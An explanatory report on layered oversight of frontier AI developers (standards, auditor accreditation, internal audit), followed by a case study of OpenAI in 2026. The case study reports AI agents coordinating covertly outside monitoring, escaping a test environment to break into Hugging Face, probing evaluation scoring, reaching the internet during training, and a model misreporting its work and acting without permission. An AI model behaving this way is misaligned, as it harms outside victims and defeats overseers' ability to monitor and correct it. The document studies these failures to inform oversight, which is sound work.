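# Layered oversight of frontier AI developers: national standards, external accreditation and internal assurance

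## The three layers and what each one checks

In layered oversight, several bodies with different powers and different access check the same institution's work. In artificial intelligence, the institutions are frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Laws identify these companies by the computing power they use in training, their revenue, or both. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of them in the United States at five to ten, and the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

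Governments take an interest in these companies mainly because of catastrophic risk, the risk of mass casualties or very large damage from a model. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer systems on a large scale. Each law sets its own threshold for how much harm counts as catastrophic.

Anyone who wants to check on such a risk depends heavily on the developer. It employs most of the people who understand the model, keeps the training records, and sees how the model behaves before anyone outside does. It also has commercial reasons to interpret the evidence favorably. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the company deciding whether a system is too risky to release is also competing on speed and market position, and they describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.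 Even honest employees can read an ambiguous test result too favorably when a launch is days away. Ball and Ramakrishnan call the public's reliance on developers for information about risk "disturbing", but they expect it to remain necessary even if strong regulation arrives and outside auditing grows far beyond its present capacity.

Layered schemes combine three kinds of check. A public authority sets a binding minimum standard that every developer must meet. An outside auditor, usually one approved by an authority, examines the developer. The developer also runs checks on itself, known as internal assurance, which range from model testing and risk review to audits by an internal team that reports to the board. The FRONTIER Act, a proposed US federal law, contains all three.

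| | Public minimum standard | Outside audit | Internal assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the test | A legislature or regulator, sometimes by adopting a standard that a technical body wrote | The law, the developer's own published plan, or a technical standard | The developer, within whatever the law requires |
| Who applies it | The regulator, or a court after a breach | The auditor | The developer's testers, risk staff and internal auditors |
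| What evidence they see | Published documents, incident reports, audit reports, and whatever the regulator can compel | Non-public records, models and staff, as far as the law or a contract gives access | In principle, everything the company has |
| What they can order | Fines, corrections and, under some laws, a halt | Usually nothing; the auditor can withhold a good opinion and report the reasons | A delay or a fix, if management has granted that power; otherwise only advice |

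The internal team can see nearly everything but management can overrule it, while the regulator can give orders but sees comparatively little. Oversight therefore depends a good deal on what information passes between the layers, such as whether anyone outside the company hears that management overruled a warning, or whether the regulator gets the auditor's full report or a summary that the company has edited.

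Having all three layers on paper also doesn't guarantee that they have any effect. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage says governing frontier AI requires three things: a detailed account of what counts as safe and secure enough, incentives for developers to comply with it, and evidence that they are complying. A scheme that required annual audits but lacked the first would give auditors little to hold the company to.

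### Approving the institution and approving the auditor

The word "accreditation" has two meanings that are easily confused. An outside body accredits a hospital or university by deciding that the whole institution meets the body's standards. In most AI schemes, an authority accredits the auditor by deciding that a person or organisation is competent and independent enough to audit others. Statutes also call this second kind of accreditation licensing, designation or registration.

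Accrediting an organisation and licensing its auditor have different consequences when something goes wrong. A hospital that loses its accreditation has itself failed, but if an AI auditor loses its licence, the developers it used to audit carry on as before, perhaps with a new auditor. Approval of an auditor is also not a judgement of the companies it audits, so a developer could truthfully announce that a government-approved auditor had examined it even if the auditor's report was damning.

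Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with tiered certificates. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. This body could hold auditors to account, for example by revoking their accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards.

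Brundage and colleagues also grade audits on a scale of four assurance levels. At the lower levels, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust and can mainly assess the properties of a particular system. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. A statement that an approved auditor examined a company could therefore refer to very different amounts of scrutiny.

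### Following the plan, and whether the plan is any good

Many developers publish a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Outsiders can carry out a compliance audit, which checks whether the developer did what the law or its own framework says, or an adequacy assessment, which checks whether following the framework would reduce the risk enough.

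Suppose a framework promises that staff will put 200 written questions about dangerous viruses to every new model, and will hold the model back if it answers more than a set share correctly. The company passes its compliance audit if an auditor confirms that staff asked all 200, marked the answers honestly and respected the limit. It takes a different kind of expert to judge whether the test is adequate, which depends on how much written questions reveal about the help the model could give someone who spends weeks in a laboratory and can show it the dish on camera.

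American meat inspection shows how wide this gap can get. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to write and follow their own plans for finding and controlling contamination. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, recount how this went. The department had inspectors in every plant continuously, but these inspectors could judge only whether staff were carrying out the plan. They lacked the expertise in microbial contamination to judge its design. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they would need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the plant's analysis of its hazards was incomplete. (The 47 were just under 1% of all plants, so the rate may not hold for the rest.)

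A second distinction is between outputs, which are what an institution produces, and outcomes, which are what happens in the world as a result. A developer's outputs include its models and safety reports. One outcome is whether criminals break into more company networks with a new model's help. A developer can improve its outputs, with longer reports and better test scores, while outcomes stay the same or get worse.

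In food safety, investigators could measure both outputs and outcomes. Salmonella on meat, an output of the plants, fell by about 10 to 60% after the new rules, depending on the product. Illness is the outcome, and the combined incidence of seven bacterial infections from food fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer warn that these before-and-after figures do not control for other causes. There is no comparable series of outcomes for catastrophic AI risk, and several years without a catastrophe could result from good oversight or from bad oversight and good luck. Overseers of frontier AI will therefore mostly judge outputs and plans, which makes the adequacy of the plans more important than it would be in a field with many small accidents to count.

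### Why leave so much to the company?

The theory behind layering is older than the AI debate. In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite (1982) argued that governments often failed to control corporate crime partly because they could never afford enough inspectors. He compared inspections at one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and staff knew in advance. The company's own compliance group sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The company's inspectors also tended to be better trained, and they knew where to look.

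Companies may therefore be more capable of checking themselves than the government is. They are not necessarily more willing, and Braithwaite regarded this as the fundamental weakness of voluntary self-regulation. His remedy, enforced self-regulation, works as follows:

- Each company writes its own rules, fitted to its own operations.
- A government agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. It may not approve anything that falls short of minimum standards in legislation, and outside groups can comment.
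- Once the agency has approved the rules, breaking them is an offence.
- An internal compliance group enforces the rules from day to day. Government inspectors spend most of their time auditing this group's independence and toughness, with occasional spot checks of the business itself.
- If management overrules the compliance group, the group's director must tell the agency. A director who keeps quiet commits a crime.

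Ayres and Braithwaite later included a revised and expanded version of the article in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which is how many readers know the idea. The article already contains most of what AI legislators now discuss: the company's own framework, a legal floor beneath it, and an internal team with some protection from management. It does not include a private auditor. In Braithwaite's design, the state audits the internal team, a job that AI schemes usually give to a private firm.

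Coglianese and Lazer asked when a regulator should choose management-based regulation, which intervenes when a firm plans by requiring it to analyse its hazards and write procedures for them. A regulator can instead intervene when the firm acts, by prescribing a technology, or at the result, by setting a level of performance that the firm must reach. Prescribing a technology works if firms are much alike and their methods are stable. Setting a performance level works if the regulator can measure the harm, or something closely tied to it, at reasonable cost. When neither condition holds, requiring firms to plan may be the best option left.

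Frontier AI seems to fit that description. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI systems differ too much and change too fast for a regulator to specify the right design or a single performance test in advance. They make an exception for narrow uses. Regulators can apply the standard braking test to a car's braking system whether or not it contains AI. A general-purpose model has no equivalent test, because people use it for so many different things.

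Requiring a plan doesn't mean that the firm will write a good one, or follow it. Coglianese and Lazer set out the firm's incentives in a small model. Let *C* be the cost of planning, *M* the firm's gain or loss from carrying out its plan, and *E(M)* what it expects *M* to be before it has done the planning. The government's task depends on the signs of two quantities:

- If *E(M) − C* and *M* are both positive, the firm plans and follows through without any law.
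- If *E(M) − C* is negative but *M* would turn out positive, the government need only compel the planning. Massachusetts took this approach to toxic chemicals. The law did not oblige plants to carry out their plans, yet in one survey about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.
- If *E(M) − C* is positive but *M* turns out negative, the firm plans, dislikes what it finds and shelves it. The government has to enforce the follow-through.
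- If both are negative, the government has to enforce planning and follow-through alike. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case.

In the third case, a firm that knows it must carry out whatever its plan contains has a reason to plan less, or to leave out findings that would be expensive to act on. A law that bound AI developers to their own frameworks without specifying what a framework must cover would give them the same reason to write thin ones. This is a strong argument for pairing compliance audits with some assessment of whether the frameworks are adequate.

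Management-based rules have produced some encouraging results, but their record is not strong. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash conclude that such strategies can produce positive results, but that these are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for society to rely mainly on the strategies for environmental protection. Oversight of frontier AI may have to rely on them more heavily than that for lack of an alternative.

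### Overseeing the company or the model

A law could regulate models above a certain size, particular uses of AI, or the companies that develop it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the company, which they call entity-based regulation. Their main example of the model-based approach is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that was vetoed. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Training compute was a rough measure of capability, and it soon looked less reliable. OpenAI's o1 models improved partly by using more computing power when answering a question, and the small version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics while almost certainly falling below the threshold.

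A threshold based directly on dangerous abilities would have a different problem, since a developer could stay outside the law by not looking for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead suggest a threshold based on spending, such as $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Some risks also come from how a developer runs its company or how its models work in combination. A developer might guard an important algorithm badly and lose it to a foreign government. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such failures. Two models that are tolerable separately could be dangerous together if one is a capable autonomous agent and the other holds unpublished data on biological threats. An auditor who tested each model in isolation would miss all of these problems. Internal assurance in particular only makes sense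 at the company level, because it relies on the company's board and security staff.

Brundage and colleagues agree that auditors should examine the whole organisation, but they define frontier AI by capability. They count a system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art, because they consider capability more directly related to risk than spending or computing power is. A spending trigger would miss a company that reached the frontier cheaply. A capability trigger would catch it, but somebody would have to measure capability in a way that courts would accept, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can settle such technical questions in advance.

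### When every check misses the same fault

Adding more checkers can lead each one to take less responsibility. The internal team may pass a doubtful model because the auditors will also examine it, the auditors may rely on the internal team's tests, and the regulator may simply file the auditors' report. Coglianese and Lazer warn that private certification creates "another layer of agency problems", meaning that the regulator depends on two parties whose interests differ from its own. Auditors whom the firm selects and pays probably have a reason to be a little more lenient than government inspectors. The regulator also has to establish whether the firm complied and, if it didn't, whether the auditor should have noticed.

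Braithwaite's partial answer to this was to give named people duties they could not pass on. A compliance director who faces prosecution for hiding an overruled warning can't assume somebody else will raise it. He conceded that no arrangement could fully guarantee the compliance group's independence, and that companies would write some rules to suit themselves. More broadly, he argued that "there can be strength in the convergence of weaknesses", meaning that a mix of methods can work if each covers gaps the others leave.

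The value of having three layers depends on whether they miss different faults. Suppose, for illustration, that an internal team, an outside auditor and a regulator each miss 20% of serious faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given fault is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so about 8 in every 1,000 serious faults get through.

Now suppose that 10% of faults have a feature that defeats all three checks. Each check still misses 20% overall, so it must miss about 11.1% of the remaining faults (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111 = 0.20). The share that all three miss is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111³, or about 10.1%. That is 101 faults out of 1,000 instead of 8. Examining the checks one at a time would not reveal this difference, because each still misses 20% of faults.

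A third check helps much less when the checks share a blind spot. If their misses are independent, it cuts the share of faults that get through from 4% to 0.8%. With the shared blind spot, it cuts that share only from 11.1% to 10.1%, and further checks with the same blind spot can't bring it below 10%. Halving the blind spot, while each check still misses 20% of faults, lowers the share that gets past three checks to about 5.4%.

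The most likely source of such a blind spot is evidence that the developer chose. The US Food and Drug Administration used to visit fish processors once a year. Coglianese and Lazer report that on about half of these visits the relevant production line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the firm's paperwork. They add that the hazards only a firm's own experts could find are often the easiest for the firm to keep to itself. AI assessors are in a similar position. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that draws on non-public information.

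All three layers can miss the same risk even if nobody hides anything. If the developer's framework omits a risk, and the internal team, the auditor and the regulator all work from that framework, none of them will look for it. If they all use the same tests, any error in those tests affects all three. A model that deliberately underperformed during testing would mislead everyone who relied on the results, and Brundage and colleagues expect such underperformance to become more likely as systems improve.

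The remedy is to get some of the evidence in other ways. Auditors can pick their own samples, design their own tests, and test the internal checkers. Braithwaite describes a drug company manager who suspected his laboratory staff of recording weak batches as full strength, and who occasionally slipped understrength product into their samples to see if they would report it. An auditor could similarly submit a deliberately flawed model to learn which faults the internal team misses and which ones nobody catches. Employees can also provide evidence, since they see things that never reach an auditor. Brundage argues that the stronger a company's whistleblower protections are, the more an absence of complaints can count as evidence that nothing is badly wrong.

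## OpenAI in 2026: internal checks, a serious incident and outside assessors

At the start of 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a detailed process for judging dangerous models, a board committee that could hold back a release, and several years' experience working with outside testers. In July its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. Enough has since become public for outsiders to trace how early warnings were passed along within OpenAI and where they stopped.

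### How OpenAI judges its own models

OpenAI calls its frontier AI framework the Preparedness Framework. It first published the document in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff track three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. There are two thresholds:

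- A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm. It needs adequate safeguards before release.
- A model with Critical capability could open routes to severe harm that did not exist before. It also needs adequate safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it.

OpenAI put some other capabilities, including long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, in a separate research category because it did not yet have mature tests for them. Much of what went wrong in July falls into that category.

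An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are good enough and makes recommendations. Management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Since 2024 the board's Safety and Security Committee has also had the power to delay launches, according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*. The committee is now part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company.

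The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions had also held up other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's obligations to its charitable mission, calls this encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in.

Outsiders mostly learn about these decisions from system cards, the reports on testing and safeguards that OpenAI publishes with its models. A system card describes a model that OpenAI has decided to release, so it is little help in judging what the company does with models it is still testing.

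In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. OpenAI faces penalties in California if it breaks this one. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found the enforceable document weaker. The new framework largely covers models that OpenAI releases, while the Preparedness Framework also applies to models in internal use. The new framework also contains no commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level, and it makes consulting outsiders optional. Coglianese and Lazer's model of planning incentives would predict roughly this for a company that must carry out whatever it writes down.

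### The missing auditor

Large companies often organize their internal checks using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. The first line is the people who run the business and are responsible for its risks. At OpenAI, these are the teams that train and ship models. The second line is the specialists who set limits and challenge those teams, such as the Safety Advisory Group. The third line is internal audit, a team that does neither job and tells the board whether the other two lines are working.

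The safety team decides whether a model is too risky. An internal auditor would check whether that team saw the right evidence, whether anyone overruled it, and whether the monitoring it relies on was switched on.

This third line is hard to find at OpenAI. The Safety and Security Committee comes closest, but its members are part-time directors. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the non-profit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Every member of the non-profit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

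OpenAI was probably not unusual in this. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, saw little evidence that assurance at frontier developers extended to governance, organisational controls or compliance with the companies' own frameworks. They propose audits at three levels:

- Model-level audits examine whether tests for dangerous capabilities are valid and whether the model's safeguards work. They give the most direct evidence about the source of the risk, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest.
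- System-level audits examine access controls, monitoring and incident response in live operation. Ordinary IT auditors already have many of the necessary skills. These audits can't show how dangerous the model itself is.
- Governance-level audits examine who makes decisions and what information reaches the board. They are the cheapest, and their findings last longest, but a company can pass one while its technical controls are failing. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies on paper, and it still left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

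An in-house team or an outside firm could do this work. An in-house team has the most access and keeps sensitive material inside the company. However, outsiders may doubt its independence, and the employees with the right technical skills may have built the controls they would be auditing. An outside firm looks more independent and brings established methods, but it knows less about the company's technology and may be selling it consulting services too. It also needs access to secrets that the developer may be unwilling to share.

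Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief audit executive inside the company bring in outside specialists. The executive can then keep the most sensitive evidence while the specialists work from validated answers. They cite METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the underlying evidence. This protects the company's secrets but again leaves the outside specialist relying on the company's word.

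Deciding how often auditors should visit is also difficult. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but the computing power used to train frontier models doubles roughly every six months. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest adding rapid six-to-eight-week reviews when something unexpected happens. They based these judgements on auditing practice elsewhere and did not test the options at an AI company.

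### The Hugging Face incident

Not For Private Gain pieced together the following sequence, largely from what OpenAI and its researchers disclosed afterwards:

- From 12 May, agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages on an improvised board. A team at OpenAI noticed such messages in May but did not understand their significance.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation. They advised that stopping it "was not required".
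- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI's repairs happened to wipe the message board, and the agents found another way to communicate three days later.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.
- Over a weekend in mid-July, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They stole internal credentials and copied private code.
- On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. It had taken about a week to realise this, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

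OpenAI's staff had therefore seen signs of trouble at least three times, but it was the victim who raised the alarm. OpenAI had monitors that could check the models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but it later acknowledged that they did not run on the evaluations involved. A system-level audit might have caught this gap, because comparing a list of evaluations with a list of monitored ones takes no special insight into AI. But only about two months passed between the first messages and the attack, so a rapid review that began in mid-May would have finished only shortly before the attack.

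OpenAI's release process was of little use here because the trouble arose during testing, in an evaluation that was part of the company's effort to find out how dangerous its models were. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier incidents.

Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. Hindsight makes warnings look clearer, and the group has long been critical of OpenAI, but an OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Anthropic's and Meta's models also got into other organisations' systems, in their case after someone accidentally left them in an environment that wasn't sealed off.

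### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to investigate. They planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

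The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, far too many for the three investigators to read, so they used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the reading. A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them or misled them. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

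METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts free access and credits from developers, but not payment for its assessments. This rule removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the investigation still depended on OpenAI for the transcripts, the tool for reading them and the credits. If the model had consistently misread or hidden something, more credits would not have revealed it.

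The investigators' report, published in August, established how many agents took part and how they had coordinated. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation scored them. The investigators were frank about the limits of their methods. They wrote that the AI systems they used had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", a passage that Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

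OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually got. They also said they had worried about deterring other developers from inviting outsiders in after an accident, and that this had affected how they drafted and redacted the report. A regulator with a legal right of entry would not have this worry, because it would not need an invitation.

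METR and Redwood were also testing OpenAI's monitoring system around the same time. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each worked with the company's internal code, documents and some of its technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, at least one of which could have let agents act unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its working safeguards, but the researchers did not verify the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers were not free to disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the summary.

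### Stopping earlier

In August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a new model it was preparing, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, so it stopped any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). That month it also paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. This pause lasted two weeks, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

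When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, it had not yet written the part of its framework that was meant to specify safeguards for Critical models. It had planned to write that part before any model reached the level. An auditor checking compliance could have confirmed that OpenAI tested Astra and paused work, as the framework required. Only an assessor judging the framework's adequacy would have asked the more important question of what OpenAI planned to do next.

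OpenAI proposed a partial answer on 29 September, in guidelines for reinforcement learning. It wants developers to work towards having a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Safety cases are an established practice in aviation and nuclear power. One for a training run might claim that the model can't cause serious harm outside the company, and support this with evidence on three points:

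- Alignment, or whether the model tries to do what its developers intend. Developers should check that training does not reward cheating, and should track whether the model recognises when it is being tested.
- Containment. Developers should have their own models attack the barriers around the training environment, and then close any gaps they find.
- Monitoring. Developers should keep records that agents can't alter, and run live monitoring that alerts a person and pauses the run before harm occurs.

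Under such an arrangement, the developer has to argue that the run is safe, whereas previously someone had to show that it was dangerous enough to stop. This would have made it harder to advise in June that stopping the evaluation was not required. But *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft would be difficult. The guidelines also did not cover models in internal or public use.

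OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by 18 November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access and to monitor all internal uses that involve tools. The paper says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, but doesn't commit it to doing so. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training found a gap in the new barriers and gained limited internet access, after which OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

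Internal tests led OpenAI to shelve the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse about continuing tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. The blogger thezvi quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* and praises OpenAI for making the decision and publicizing it.

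Shelving the model was a real sacrifice, less than a month after the release of GPT-6 Astra and at a time when Anthropic had a strong competing model. But it was an easier decision than stopping the July evaluation would have been, because OpenAI had tests for the behaviour, a comparison with an earlier model and a release date that forced a decision. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. An assistant that misreports its work is also a poor product, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to shelve it. The case is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that its safety staff feared but customers would love.

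OpenAI has argued that developers shouldn't make such decisions alone. On 30 November it proposed industry-wide limits on how capable models may become before developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards, starting with the ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour. It cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

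### Voluntary outside assessment

After the summer's incidents, developers promised outsiders more access. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with continuing access to its models, data and staff. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access".

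On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of several developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that Trump called "morally binding". The signatories agreed to monitor risks, establish internal controls, have outside auditors or evaluators assess those controls, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings and the response. As written, this resembles the three lines model with an outside audit added, but it is not backed by a public minimum standard.

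The signatories did not define who could act as an assessor or what independence meant. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could therefore both keep the promise even if one's assessment was much less rigorous than the other's. The gap she describes is real, although she runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter qualifications for assessors.

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Anthropic has said that the standards for access, reporting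 and funding are not settled, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms in detail.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for confidential information to come out, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
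| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its own tests may have missed | Versions of the model and records from that run; METR sets its own priorities within it | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, test results, safety-case documents and approved staff | Findings, except results about models used only inside OpenAI |
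| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, not defined further | Some findings; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

This work is substantial and addresses relevant questions. Transluce might find any gaps in OpenAI's tests, and METR can look for misbehaviour that both the tests and the monitors missed. Goodfire acts more like a contractor helping OpenAI improve its models.

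However, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own framework, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's main job. They also won't examine how OpenAI handles internal warnings, the part of the system that failed most clearly before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depended on the two sides agreeing on its scope. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a longer assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results influence releases.

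Critics said this was not employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, noted that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both sides.

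The restriction on staff contact matters more because OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety in October. The company said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to tell an assessor something awkward.

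### Who controls what gets published

Developers and evaluators publicly agree that assessors should be independent. Anthropic's Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October.

Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose that it has made major redactions.

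The companies reasonably worry that an embedded evaluator might learn how a company trains its models and then go to work for a rival. A full account of a weakness could also help someone exploit it. The companies have discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

Evaluators object that confidential information can also be safety evidence. For example, details of how OpenAI rewards a model in training could help a competitor and also explain why the model cheats. If the company alone decides which details are confidential, it can weaken a finding without changing the conclusion. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

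The terms for outside assessors have improved somewhat over the year. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and told readers that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions. Under the November terms, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

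An opinion article in the Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to withhold, and that the public version should record any major disagreement. This would let a company protect dangerous details without judging its own requests for secrecy. Neither the accord nor the November agreements created such a reviewer, so the main thing an evaluator can do is tell readers that something is missing.

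### California goes to court

On the day OpenAI announced the four agreements, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. He calls the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, and says it was one of 80 known incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that this figure comes from OpenAI's reports to his office of cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, and does not mean 80 confirmed attacks.

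OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide standards.

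Bonta is suing under general state law, accusing OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the penalties would total $400,000, about the value of the credits METR and Redwood used in their investigation. A court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter far more to the company than the penalties. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

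## Illinois and California: mandatory audits and approved auditors

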